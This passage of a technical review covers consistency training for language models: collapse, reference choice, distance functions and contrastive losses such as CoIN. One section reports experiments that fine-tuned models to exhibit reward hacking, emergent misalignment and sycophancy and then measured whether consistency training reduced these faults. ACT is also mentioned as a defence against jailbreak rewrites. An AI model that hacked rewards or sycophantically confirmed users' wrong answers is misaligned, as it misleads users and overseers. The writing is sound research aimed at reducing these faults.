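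Chen and He left open why SimSiam avoids collapse. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers an explanation based on the component shared by all of the network's outputs. This component dominates the outputs as a network collapses, but with a predictor and a stop-gradient, part of the gradient counteracts it.

These findings apply only partly to language models. The hidden-layer losses in ACT, MLPCT and AttCT have no predictor, and SimSiam collapsed without one even with the stop-gradient. Detaching a moving reference therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model won't collapse. But collapse is a smaller risk in fine-tuning. SimSiam starts from random weights, has no other objective, and passes over its images 100 times. Fine-tuning with ACT starts from a capable model, which would have to change more to collapse, and it has less time to do so because it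 makes only a few passes over hundreds or thousands of prompts.

The starting point matters even more when the reference is frozen. Grill and colleagues trained an image network to match a fixed network with random weights. The trained network did not collapse, but its accuracy was only 18.8%, compared with 1.4% for the random network. Vision researchers needed targets that improved during training because their initial targets contained almost no useful information. A trained language model's states already support good answers to many prompts, so freezing them is much more attractive.

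### A model that answered "Yes" to everything

Collapse has happened in training on true paraphrases. In the work on chest X-rays published in March 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan first fine-tuned their model with a loss that only rewarded matching outputs. The loss compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for each pair of paraphrased questions with a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, so neither wording was the target. Within the first epoch (one pass over the training data), the model was answering "Yes" to every question about every image. Its answers to paraphrases were almost perfectly consistent, but its accuracy had fallen to chance.

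Adding a cross-entropy loss on the correct answers prevented this, and accuracy stayed above 80% throughout training. Giving this loss less weight risked partial collapse, while giving it more reduced the gain in consistency.

This loss compared only two output probabilities, which a model can make constant while its hidden states still vary. Collapse may be harder to reach when a loss compares thousands of entries at many layers. Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't try detaching or freezing one side. A frozen reference would have penalised the constant "Yes" wherever the original model answered "No". It would have needed no labels, but it would also have preserved the original model's mistakes.

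### Which design each method uses

Most hidden-layer methods for language models use a frozen reference:

| Method | Kind of pair | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, Irpan and colleagues | wrapped prompts | frozen, from the initial weights |
| ACT, Shah and colleagues | jailbreak rewrites | frozen, cached before training |
| MLPCT and AttCT, Gautam and colleagues | wrapped prompts | frozen, with the LoRA matrices switched off |
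| ACT, Africa and Mani | wrapped prompts | detached and recomputed at each step |
| Output matching, Sadanandan and Behzadan | paraphrases | symmetric |

Africa and Mani describe running the reference through the model in evaluation mode and detaching the resulting states before they process the variant. Evaluation mode turns off dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, but leaves LoRA on. They mention no step that disables the LoRA matrices or restores the initial weights, so the reference states appear to change as the model trains. If so, their ACT differs from the original in more than the scale of its loss. With a small learning rate and three passes over the data, the states may not have changed much, but they don't report the amount.

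None of these studies isolates the effect of the stop-gradient, either on paraphrases or on wrapped prompts. The ablations by Irpan and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues all kept the reference frozen. The case for freezing it rests on the algebra, on image models and on ACT working with a frozen reference. A direct test would train a separate copy of the same model with each of the four references, using the same paraphrases, then measure consistency, accuracy and how far apart unrelated prompts remain.

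### Choosing the phrasing to copy

Training against a frozen reference teaches the model to treat the paraphrase as the original model treated the reference prompt, mistakes included. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings. It gets 60 right in both, 10 right only in the original wording, 10 right only in the paraphrase and 20 wrong in both, so its accuracy is 70% with either wording. If training made it answer every paraphrase exactly as it had answered the original wording, the two answers would always agree, but accuracy would still be 70%. Using the better wording of each pair as the reference would raise accuracy to 80%, and always using the worse one would lower it to 60%.

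In some systems, one wording is a strong candidate for the reference. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. On the exact instruction used in its training, the model's cross-entropy was 0.0002, which corresponds to giving the right action a probability of 99.98%. On a paraphrase it was 2.68, or about 7%. The training instruction is clearly the better target here, but adding a consistency term to ordinary training on paraphrases had no detectable benefit. Success on paraphrased instructions changed by −2.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −7.2 to +3.2.

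Ordinary questions rarely have such a privileged wording, and one alternative is to use all the wordings at once. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) introduced an output-level method of this sort, swarm distillation, for alternative task templates. *Flip-Flop Consistency* includes a proof of what it does. If $q_1, \ldots, q_K$ are the detached output distributions for $K$ templates, $\bar q$ is their average and $p$ is the distribution in training, then

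$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \operatorname{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p) = \operatorname{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \operatorname{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q)$$

The last sum does not depend on $p$, so training on all the targets has the same gradient as training on their average. Squared error on hidden states works the same way, with $\bar r$ in place of $\bar q$.

Training every wording toward the average prediction helps when most wordings lead to the right answer and hurts when most do not. For example, if three wordings give the right answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, training pulls the first down to the average of 0.4. Swarm distillation still raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter T0 model on 9 of 11 datasets, measured on the combined predictions of all templates. The gain was about ten points on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

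Averaging hidden states is riskier than averaging probabilities because the result may be a vector that the model never produces for any prompt, whereas an average of probability distributions is always a valid distribution.

### When the reference model is already at fault

Africa and Mani studied a more serious form of copied error. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, applied consistency training, and measured how often the fault appeared before and after. The faults were:

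- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material (here, risky financial advice) leads to harmful behaviour in general;
- spurious correlation, such as rating a restaurant by whether the review mentions "ambiance";
- sycophancy, tested by whether the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

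They ran ACT and BCT 20 times on each fault, using models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The table shows the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent and the average change in its frequency, in percentage points.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
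| Sycophancy | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Both methods were very effective against the first two faults. ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs, while BCT's result for sycophancy is compatible with chance. This is the reverse of what Irpan and colleagues found, and Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the state of the model before consistency training. Irpan and colleagues' models were rarely sycophantic on reference prompts, so their targets were sound. The altered models were already sycophantic in general, so their responses to reference prompts were often sycophantic too.

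That explanation is plausible but incomplete for ACT. In ACT's greatest-common-divisor example, the reference prompt contains no user's answer for the model to agree with. The variant asks whether the user's answer is right, which is a different task and ends in different words. Matching the two could have removed information that the model needs to check the user's answer. The cause would then be a poor pair of prompts rather than a copied error, and the results do not show which explanation is right.

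The financial-advice pairs are easier to interpret. The variant adds a sentence in which the user accepts significant risks for higher returns, and Africa and Mani used prompts with that sentence to instil the fault. The reference prompt lacks the sentence, so the model probably behaved better on it, and copying that behaviour would then reduce the fault. Gautam and colleagues found a similar pattern with models that misbehaved mainly when given a particular system prompt. BCT trained them to respond as they did without that prompt, and their misbehaviour with the prompt fell almost to zero.

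The danger also depends on whether the model has been instruction-tuned. Across their consistency methods, Africa and Mani found that sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Most people who apply ACT will start from an instruction-tuned model, so the average sycophancy result probably overstates their risk.

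### Filtering the references

The usual response to copied errors is to train only on references that the model already handles well. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. They say they guarded against this by keeping only prompts on which the model's original behaviour was safe, as in their jailbreak filter.

Irpan and colleagues point out that an earlier method for reducing sycophancy does not enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong, which implies that theirs does. This is reasonable if the only aim is to make the model ignore a user's suggestion, since a model that gives the same wrong answer with and without the suggestion has ignored it. Accuracy on unaltered questions also did not fall much. With paraphrases, the aim is usually a correct answer to every wording, so the filter has to check for correctness as well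 as safe behaviour.

An alternative to filtering is to take the targets from a less faulty model. When testing output-level methods on reward hacking, Africa and Mani replaced up to half of the faulty model's training answers with answers from another model. Answers from the original instruction-tuned model of the same size reduced the fault further, but answers from a much larger one made the training less effective. Fewer models can supply hidden-state targets, because a model of another size usually has vectors of a different length, and even when the lengths match, the same entry may not represent the same feature. The natural source is therefore an earlier version of the same model.

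Filtering paraphrases by correctness also shrinks the training set. In the example of 100 questions, 20 pairs have no correctly answered wording to copy and 60 have no error to fix, which leaves 20 useful pairs. For those, the trainer needs to know which answer is right, so the method loses the advantage of working without labels. A trainer who has the right answers could also train on them directly, using both wordings and no alignment loss.

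## Squared error, cosine and the scale of activations

The loss measures how far the variant's state is from the reference state. ACT uses squared error, which depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. MLPCT uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle. The choice therefore affects which layers, tokens and entries have the most influence on training.

### Four distances

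Take a variant state $h$ and a reference state $r$, with entries $h_k$ and $r_k$. Gautam and colleagues compared four ways of measuring the difference:

- squared error, $\|h - r\|^2 = \sum_k (h_k - r_k)^2$;
- smooth L1, $\sum_k s(h_k - r_k)$, where $s(x)$ is usually $x^2/2$ for differences smaller than 1 and $|x| - 1/2$ for larger ones, so a large difference counts in proportion to its size rather than its square;
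- cosine distance, $1 - \cos(h, r)$, where $\cos(h, r) = h \cdot r \,/\, (\|h\|\,\|r\|)$;
- normalised squared error, which divides each vector by its own length before taking the squared error.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, $r = (3, 4)$ and $h = (4, 3)$. Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Multiplying both vectors by ten leaves the angle between them unchanged:

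| Distance | (4, 3) and (3, 4) | (40, 30) and (30, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 200 |
| Smooth L1 | 1 | 19 |
| Cosine distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Normalised squared error | 0.08 | 0.08 |

One identity connects squared error to cosine distance:

$$\|h - r\|^2 = \big(\|h\| - \|r\|\big)^2 + 2\,\|h\|\,\|r\|\,\big(1 - \cos(h, r)\big)$$

The first term measures the difference in length, which cosine distance leaves out. The second is the cosine distance multiplied by twice the product of the lengths. In the example the lengths are equal, so the first term is zero and the second is 2 × 25 × 0.04 = 2.

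The gradients also respond differently to scale. For squared error, the gradient on $h$ is $2(h - r)$, which grows from $(2, -2)$ to $(20, -20)$ when both vectors are ten times as long. For cosine distance, the gradient has length $\sin\alpha / \|h\|$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the vectors, so it shrinks from 0.056 to 0.0056. This gradient is at right angles to $h$, so it turns $h$ without pulling its length towards the reference's.

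### Large layers, tokens and entries

ACT sums squared errors over many layers and tokens. Suppose the states at a late layer are ten times as long as those at an early layer, and the angle between variant and reference is the same at both. With the numbers above, the early layer contributes 2 to the sum and the late layer contributes 200, or 99% of their combined loss. Tokens with unusually long states dominate the loss for the same reason.

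This weighting could help if the late layers matter most, but it comes from the model's activations rather than the trainer's choice, and it varies between models. Sukratii kept ACT's original loss weight for Llama 3.1 8B but halved it for the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, "to avoid Gemma residual-stream blow-up".

A few very large entries can dominate the squared error within a single vector. If the example had a third entry, 100 in the reference and 105 in the variant, the squared error would rise from 2 to 27. The new entry would account for 25 of that, although it differs by only 5% between the two vectors.

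Large entries also distort cosine distance, even when they don't change. If the third entry is 100 in both vectors, the squared error is still 2, but the cosine distance drops from 0.04 to about 0.0001. The two vectors now point in almost the same direction because of an entry that doesn't distinguish the prompts. Cosine distance therefore evens out the influence of long and short vectors, but large entries within a vector still have more influence than small ones.

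Cosine distance ignores a vector's length, and whether that matters depends on where the trainer applies it. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each attention or MLP block rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard size before using it, so the block's output depends almost entirely on the vector's direction. Length still affects the direction in later layers, because they add to the vector, and the same addition turns a short vector more than a long one. For example, adding $(1, -1)$ turns $(3, 4)$ by about 16 degrees but $(30, 40)$ by less than 2.

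MLPCT compares the expanded MLP vector. In Llama and Qwen models, doubling this vector doubles what the MLP adds to the residual stream, so its length matters. Gemma 3 models rescale the MLP's output before adding it, so the vector's overall length, which cosine distance ignores, has almost no effect on the rest of the computation.

A trainer could divide each squared error by the squared length of its reference, $\|h - r\|^2 / \|r\|^2$, to penalize differences in length without letting long vectors dominate the loss. The result is 0.08 in both columns of the table, and it would be 1 for a variant that pointed the same way as the reference but was twice as long. The published versions of ACT described above do not make this correction.

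### The comparison on Gemma 3 4B

Gautam and colleagues trained MLPCT on Gemma 3 4B with each of the four distances. Each run used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and made one pass over 4,000 wrapped prompts in which a cue suggested a wrong answer. LoRA adapted two of the four attention matrices. BRR was 0.532 before training.

| Distance | BRR after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.070 | 87% |
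| Smooth L1 | 0.094 | 82% |
| Squared error | 0.164 | 69% |
| Normalised squared error | 0.358 | 33% |

The gap between cosine distance and smooth L1 is too small to rank them. Every BRR in this set of experiments is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests the test set has about 500 questions. At that size, chance alone would often move a rate near 0.08 by 0.01 or more.

BRR also varies between similar runs. With cosine distance and all four attention matrices adapted, Gautam and colleagues report a BRR of 0.036. Sukratii, in *MLP-CT Sycophancy Checkpoints*, reports 0.070 for nearly the same set-up, starting from 0.530. The only listed difference in training settings is that Sukratii's run normalised the vectors first, which should not affect a cosine. This gap of 0.034 is larger than the one between cosine distance and smooth L1, but much smaller than the 0.288 gap between cosine distance and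 normalised squared error.

Smooth L1's lead over squared error fits the argument about large entries. If every difference between entries were smaller than 1, smooth L1 would be half the squared error and would train the model in nearly the same way. A real advantage would therefore imply that some differences were larger than 1 and that limiting their influence helped. With one run for each distance, the evidence is only suggestive.

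Squared error worked well in ACT, which applies it to the residual stream. In Gautam and colleagues' main results, ACT reduced the same model's BRR from 0.520 to 0.001. That run differed from the MLPCT run in the states it compared, in its learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and in summing the squares within each vector. The ranking in the table therefore applies to MLP activations under one set of training conditions and gives ACT users little reason to switch to cosine distance.

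### Does normalising destroy useful information?

Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure of normalised squared error to normalisation "destroying informative magnitude differences between active and inactive MLP features". The identity above shows that this can't be the whole explanation. For vectors of length 1, it reduces to

$$\left\| \frac{h}{\|h\|} - \frac{r}{\|r\|} \right\|^2 = 2\,\big(1 - \cos(h, r)\big)$$

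Normalised squared error is exactly twice the cosine distance, so its gradient is also twice as large. Neither depends on the vectors' lengths, so both discard the same information. Yet cosine distance gave the best result in the table and normalised squared error gave the worst.

Dividing a vector by its length also doesn't remove the relative differences between active and inactive features. The second entry of $(3, 4)$ is a third larger than the first, and it still is after normalisation to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Normalisation removes only the vector's overall length, which Gemma 3 cancels anyway.

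Something else must have differed between the two runs. The following explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding by Gautam and colleagues.

The most likely difference is that some implementations average the squared errors over a vector's entries, as Africa and Mani do for ACT, whereas the identity holds when the loss sums them. The MLP vectors in Gemma 3 4B have 10,240 entries, so averaging would divide both the loss and its gradient by 10,240. The loss would then be the cosine distance divided by 5,120 instead of twice the cosine distance.

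Averaging would divide ordinary squared error by the same 10,240, but the result could still be larger than the normalised version. Normalisation always makes the average squared entry 1/10,240. If the original activations had a larger average squared entry, ordinary squared error would have the larger gradient, which is consistent with the order of the two losses in the table.

### Whether the optimiser would cancel the difference

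A smaller gradient doesn't always mean slower training. Gautam and colleagues name AdamW as the optimiser in another of their experiments, and they probably used it here too. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If a weight's gradient stays near a constant value $g$, the size of each step is approximately

$$\eta \cdot \frac{|g|}{|g| + \varepsilon}$$

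Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. When $|g|$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, the step is close to $\eta$ whatever the scale of the loss, and dividing the loss by 5,120 has almost no effect. When the reduced gradient is close to $\varepsilon$ or below it, the steps shrink:

| Gradient with cosine distance | Gradient after division by 5,120 | Step size, as a share of the learning rate |
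|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 95% |
| $10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 66% |
| $10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 16% |
| $10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 2% |

With cosine distance itself, the step would be at least 99% of the learning rate in every row. Gautam and colleagues do not report gradient sizes, but values in the middle of this range are plausible. Their LoRA settings give Gemma 3 4B roughly two million trainable weights, so a gradient of length 0.1 spread evenly over them would have entries of about $7 \times 10^{-5}$.

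Gautam and colleagues accumulated gradients over eight prompts before each update, so one pass over 4,000 prompts made only 500 updates. With so few updates, a model that took much smaller steps could easily finish partly trained, and the 33% reduction in BRR might reflect that.

AdamW cancels a factor that applies to the whole loss, but it doesn't correct the balance between layers, tokens or entries, so the earlier argument about large activations still holds. Gradient clipping doesn't compensate for a small loss either, because it never enlarges small gradients.

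Another possibility is an error in the normalisation step. PyTorch, the standard library for this kind of work, normalises along an array's second axis unless the programmer specifies another. If the array is arranged by prompt, token and feature, the second axis indexes tokens. Normalising would then give every feature the same overall size across a prompt's tokens, which would erase differences between strong and weak features.

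One result counts against this. Gautam and colleagues also tried normalising before taking the cosine distance, and BRR fell from 0.070 to 0.064. If the squared-error run used the same normalisation code, that code did no harm when followed by a cosine, so the problem must lie in the squared error.

A summary post by Gautam, Shah and colleagues links to their code, which would show the axis of normalisation and whether the loss is summed or averaged. A short experiment could also test the averaging explanation. If it is correct, multiplying the averaged, normalised loss by 5,120 should reproduce the cosine result, apart from random variation. If BRR stayed near 0.358, the explanation would be wrong.

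Using a single learning rate also weakens the comparison of the other distances. The best learning rate can differ between losses, so the results in the table partly reflect how well $3 \times 10^{-6}$ suited each loss. Irpan and colleagues searched for a learning rate separately for each training method they compared, and a fair comparison of distances would need a separate search for each distance.

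### What changes with paraphrases

All four runs used wrapped prompts. If a model could match the shared tokens' states exactly, the squared error and the cosine distance would both be zero. The choice of distance would then affect how quickly training reached that match, but not the match itself.

Paraphrases may need to keep some differences in the early layers, so training on them ends in a compromise, and the distance helps determine which differences remain. Squared error would mostly reduce differences in the longest vectors, while cosine distance would weight a given angle equally in every layer. The choice of distance could therefore matter more for paraphrases than for wrapped prompts, and the ranking on Gemma 3 4B may not carry over to paraphrases.

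## Contrastive losses, which also push different requests apart

Squared error and cosine distance compare a variant's hidden state only with its reference. A contrastive loss also compares it with the states of prompts that call for a different answer. The loss falls as the variant's state becomes more similar to its reference than to those other states. It therefore covers both parts of Dasgupta and colleagues' definition of invariance.

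### How the loss works

The loss starts from one hidden state, $h$, which researchers call the anchor. Its positive, $h^+$, comes from an equivalent prompt, and its negatives, $h^-_1, h^-_2, \ldots$, come from prompts with other meanings. The most common form, InfoNCE, is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s^-_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-_j$ are the anchor's cosine similarities to the positive and to negative $j$. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that sets how much differences in similarity affect the loss.

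The fraction is the positive's share of the total. When the positive is much more similar to the anchor than any negative is, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which trains sentence vectors for ancient languages, treats this as a classification problem in which the model must pick the anchor's positive from all the sentences in a batch.

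With a single negative, the formula simplifies to

$$L = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)/\tau}\right)$$

In the two-dimensional example, the variant is at $(4, 3)$ and the reference at $(3, 4)$, with a cosine of 0.96. Suppose a different request has the state $(4, -3)$. Its cosine with the variant is 7/25, or 0.28. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponent is $-(0.96 - 0.28)/0.1 = -6.8$ and the loss is about 0.001. If the different request had a similarity of 0.95 instead, the exponent would be −0.1 and the loss about 0.64. More cases at the same temperature show what the loss responds to:

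| Similarity to positive | Similarity to negative | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.0009 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities. In the third row, the states of the equivalent prompts point in exactly the same direction, but the loss is large because the state of the different request is nearly as close. In the fourth row, the states of the equivalent prompts are 60 degrees apart, yet the loss is the smallest in the table. A low contrastive loss therefore means that equivalent prompts are closer to each other than to different ones, but their states may still differ. The last row shows a collapsed model, which the loss penalises.

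The gradients depend on $p_j$, negative $j$'s share of the sum in the denominator:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s^+} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s^-_j} = \frac{p_j}{\tau}$$

The pull on the positive is as strong as the total push on the negatives. Both grow from 0.011 when the negative is at 0.28 to 4.75 when it is at 0.95, an increase of more than 400 times.

A lower temperature concentrates the push on the most similar negatives. At a temperature of 1, a negative with a similarity of 0.9 is pushed 1.5 times as hard as one with a similarity of 0.5. The ratio rises to 55 at a temperature of 0.1, and to about 3,000 at 0.05, the value used in CoIN.

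### Hard negatives and false ones

Negatives that are already far from the anchor add little to the training signal, which comes mainly from hard negatives, requests that resemble the anchor but mean something else. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, Basu (2026) reports that the personal assistant commands "check email" and "send email" had a cosine similarity of 0.91, although they require different actions, while paraphrases of a single intent had a similarity of only 0.65. These similarities were measured between text embeddings, vectors that summarise a whole text, rather than between a chat model's hidden states. With the paraphrase as the positive and the other command as the negative, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 would be 2.67, compared with 0.004 if the negative were an unrelated request with a similarity of 0.1.

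Trainers can construct hard negatives. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a document supports a claim. Its positives are paraphrases made by translating the text into another language and back, and its negatives share the anchor's document but have the opposite label. According to the paper, these negatives give a much stronger signal than arbitrary mismatches between documents.

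Most methods take their negatives from the same batch, because the model has already computed their hidden states. These negatives are mostly easy when the batch mixes many unrelated tasks, and harder when it comes from a single task.

A batch may also contain false negatives, which are equivalent prompts that the loss treats as different. If "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" is the anchor and "Name the author of *Middlemarch*" is elsewhere in the batch, the loss pushes the two apart. If 1% of a dataset asks for the same thing as the anchor, a random batch of 64 prompts will include at least one false negative about 47% of the time. Low temperatures make this worse because they concentrate the push on the prompts most similar to the anchor, and a false negative is often the most similar one.

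### CoIN

CoIN, published in 2024, is the starting point for several later methods that apply contrastive learning to the wording of prompts. Yan and colleagues took about 52,000 examples from 25 datasets in FLAN, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. Each example, or anchor, has an instruction, an input and an answer. To make the positive, they kept the input and answer and replaced the instruction with another of the dataset's handwritten templates. To make the negative, they kept the instruction and chose an input with a different answer. For example, if the anchor's instruction is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing and the answer is yes, the negative has the same instruction but two sentences that differ in meaning.

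They chose this design after trying negatives from other tasks, which made the loss fall quickly but hardly improved robustness. They attribute this to the model's hidden states already being dissimilar across tasks. Requiring the answers to differ also guards against false negatives.

The loss compares the states of the last token, which comes after the instruction, the input and the answer. Yan and colleagues added it to the usual cross-entropy loss and trained Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. Their baseline was the same model trained on the same data with cross-entropy alone. They tested both on ten datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They used six new instructions for each dataset, though the tasks had appeared in training.

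| Change to the test instructions | Cross-entropy only | CoIN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 71.1% | 1.9 |
| Typing errors | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.8 |
| Words replaced with similar ones | 63.1% | 67.5% | 4.4 |
| Random characters added at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.5 |

Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points, although the gains in the five rows average 2.9. The smallest gain was on paraphrases, even though all the positives in training were alternative phrasings. There was also less to gain there, since the baseline scored only 1.3 points lower on paraphrases than on the unaltered instructions. With CoIN the gap was 1.7 points, so CoIN raised accuracy on paraphrases without bringing it closer to accuracy on the original wording. However, the spread across the six paraphrased instructions shrank by 1.2 points.

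The gains also varied by task. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on judging grammar and 5.4 on recognising paraphrases, but by less than 2 on judging sentiment and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Recognising paraphrases is close to what the loss trains, so part of the average gain may come from the model getting better at the tasks themselves rather than becoming more robust to how their instructions are worded.

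### States that cluster by wording

The case for negatives that share the anchor's wording is stronger if models tend to group prompts by wording. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) found this tendency in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They used language models as agents in two text-based games, one about household chores and one about finding objects on a grid. At each step the prompt gave the goal, the possible actions, what the agent could see and, in the household game, what it was carrying. Of the four prompt templates, two used line breaks but ordered the information differently, one put tags around each part, and one used running prose. Most of these are changes of format, and only the last resembles a paraphrase.

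In the household game, hidden states for different situations in the same template had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. For the same situation in different templates, the average was only 0.38 to 0.55, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for reaching its goal, barely changed these figures, even when training used all four templates.

Aissi and colleagues therefore added a contrastive term to reinforcement learning. It uses squared distances and a margin instead of a temperature:

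$$L = \max\big(\|z_i - z_j\|^2 - \|z_i - z'_i\|^2 + 1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the states for one situation in templates $i$ and $j$, and $z'_i$ is the state for another situation in template $i$. The loss is zero once the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by at least 1, whereas InfoNCE always leaves a small gradient. Because the margin is fixed, it is easier to satisfy when the states are long vectors.

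After this training, the same situation in different templates had an average similarity of 0.81 in the two Flan-T5 models and 0.94 in GPT-Neo 1.3B. But different situations in the same template still had an average similarity of 0.91 or more in all three models. The loss greatly reduced the template's influence, but on average the template still mattered at least as much as the situation.

Behaviour improved too. One version of each agent earned rewards on a single template while the contrastive term covered all four, and another earned rewards on all four without the contrastive term. On a fifth template that neither had seen, the success rates in the household game were:

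| Model | Rewards on four templates | Rewards on one, contrastive term on four |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66% | 76% |

For the 780-million-parameter model, the gain is about as large as the variation between runs. In the grid game, that model's average success on the four training templates was 3 points lower with the contrastive term. These are small models by current standards, and choosing among listed actions is a narrower task than answering open questions.

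The choice of token also matters. In Flan-T5's encoder, every token can attend to every other, so Aissi and colleagues compared the first token's states. Applying the loss to the mean of all the tokens gave success rates of 66–85% on the four templates, compared with 91–97% for the first token. In GPT-Neo, causal attention prevents the first token from attending to the rest of the prompt, so they added a special token at the start and let only that token attend to the whole prompt.

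In tests on GPT-Neo's first five layers, the loss worked best at the earliest. The special token, like a template token, is the same in every prompt, so its early states don't have to preserve a particular word from the prompt.

### Matching the answer instead of the prompt

Aissi and colleagues compared states that reflect only the prompt, because the agent had not yet chosen an action. CoIN's states come after the answer, and a later experiment shows how much this matters. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four models with CoIN on alternative task templates and measured the similarity between states for the same example in different templates, minus the similarity between states for different examples. A large gap means that the states reflect the example more than the template. They measured it at the last token of the answer and at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its reply.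 The results on tasks that were not in the training data were:

| Model | Last answer token: CoIN | Last answer token: best other method | Last prompt token: CoIN | Last prompt token: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.779 | 0.016 | 0.210 | 0.260 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.790 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.757 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.736 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.022 |

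CoIN produced a gap of 0.74 to 0.79 at the last answer token, far larger than any other method's. At the last prompt token, its lead was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models. On the Llama models, it did worse on several templates than the best schedule for ordinary fine-tuning.

CoIN's choice of pairs suggests why. The anchor and its positive always have the same answer, and the negative always has a different one. This rule prevents false negatives, but it also allows a shortcut. In a yes-or-no task, the model could give the last token one state whenever the answer is "yes" and an opposite state whenever it is "no". The loss would then be almost zero, regardless of how the model had interpreted the prompt.

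The loss can still change the prompt's states indirectly, through attention, but its gradient shrinks once the answer alone is enough to tell the examples apart. At inference, no answer is available until the model generates one.

The token's position may also make the shortcut easy. In the last layer, a token's state is used only to predict the next token, and after a complete answer the next token is usually the one that ends the reply. Every example needs the same prediction there, which may be why the other methods have gaps near zero. Training could rearrange these states with little effect on the reply.

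Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that CoIN can separate prompts paired with their answers but not prompts alone, which they describe as a failure to generalise beyond the training setting. However, CoIN fails to generalise across token positions, not across tasks. On held-out examples from the training tasks, its gap at the last answer token was 0.74 to 0.81, almost the same as on new tasks. At the last prompt token, it trailed the best schedule on both Llama models, as it did on new tasks.

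### Moving the loss to the last prompt token

The obvious remedy is to apply the loss before the answer. Sadrieh (2026) tried this on the two smaller models in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same methods. Each training group had four prompts: an anchor, a positive in another template, and two prompts for a second example with a different answer, one in the anchor's template and one in another. The loss took negatives only from within the group, so other prompts in the batch could not act as false negatives.

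The change had the intended effect on the states. At the last prompt token, the gap rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3 0.6B, while the gap at the last answer token fell to nearly zero. But the models did not become more robust. For questions the model could answer with at least one template, scores varied across templates as much as before or slightly more. The average Rouge-L score fell by 0.4 points on Llama and 4.4 on Qwen.

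This result was unexpected because, across the other methods, a larger gap at the last prompt token tended to accompany higher average performance on new tasks, with a mean correlation of 0.38 over the four models. Sadrieh concludes that aligning the prompt's states in this way is associated with better performance but does not cause it. The evidence comes from two small models, and Sadrieh used CoIN's original temperature and loss weight without tuning them for the new position.

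The gap is also an imperfect target because it compares an example with all the others in its batch, including those with the same answer. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with perfect consistency, and its state at the last prompt token depends only on the answer. If the "yes" and "no" states have a cosine of 0.9 and half the questions have each answer, the average similarity between examples is 0.95 and the gap is only 0.05. Training that raises the gap to 0.6 would push apart questions with the same answer, or move the "yes" and "no" states much further apart than necessary. Either could use model capacity without making the answers more consistent.

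### Contrastive loss or squared error

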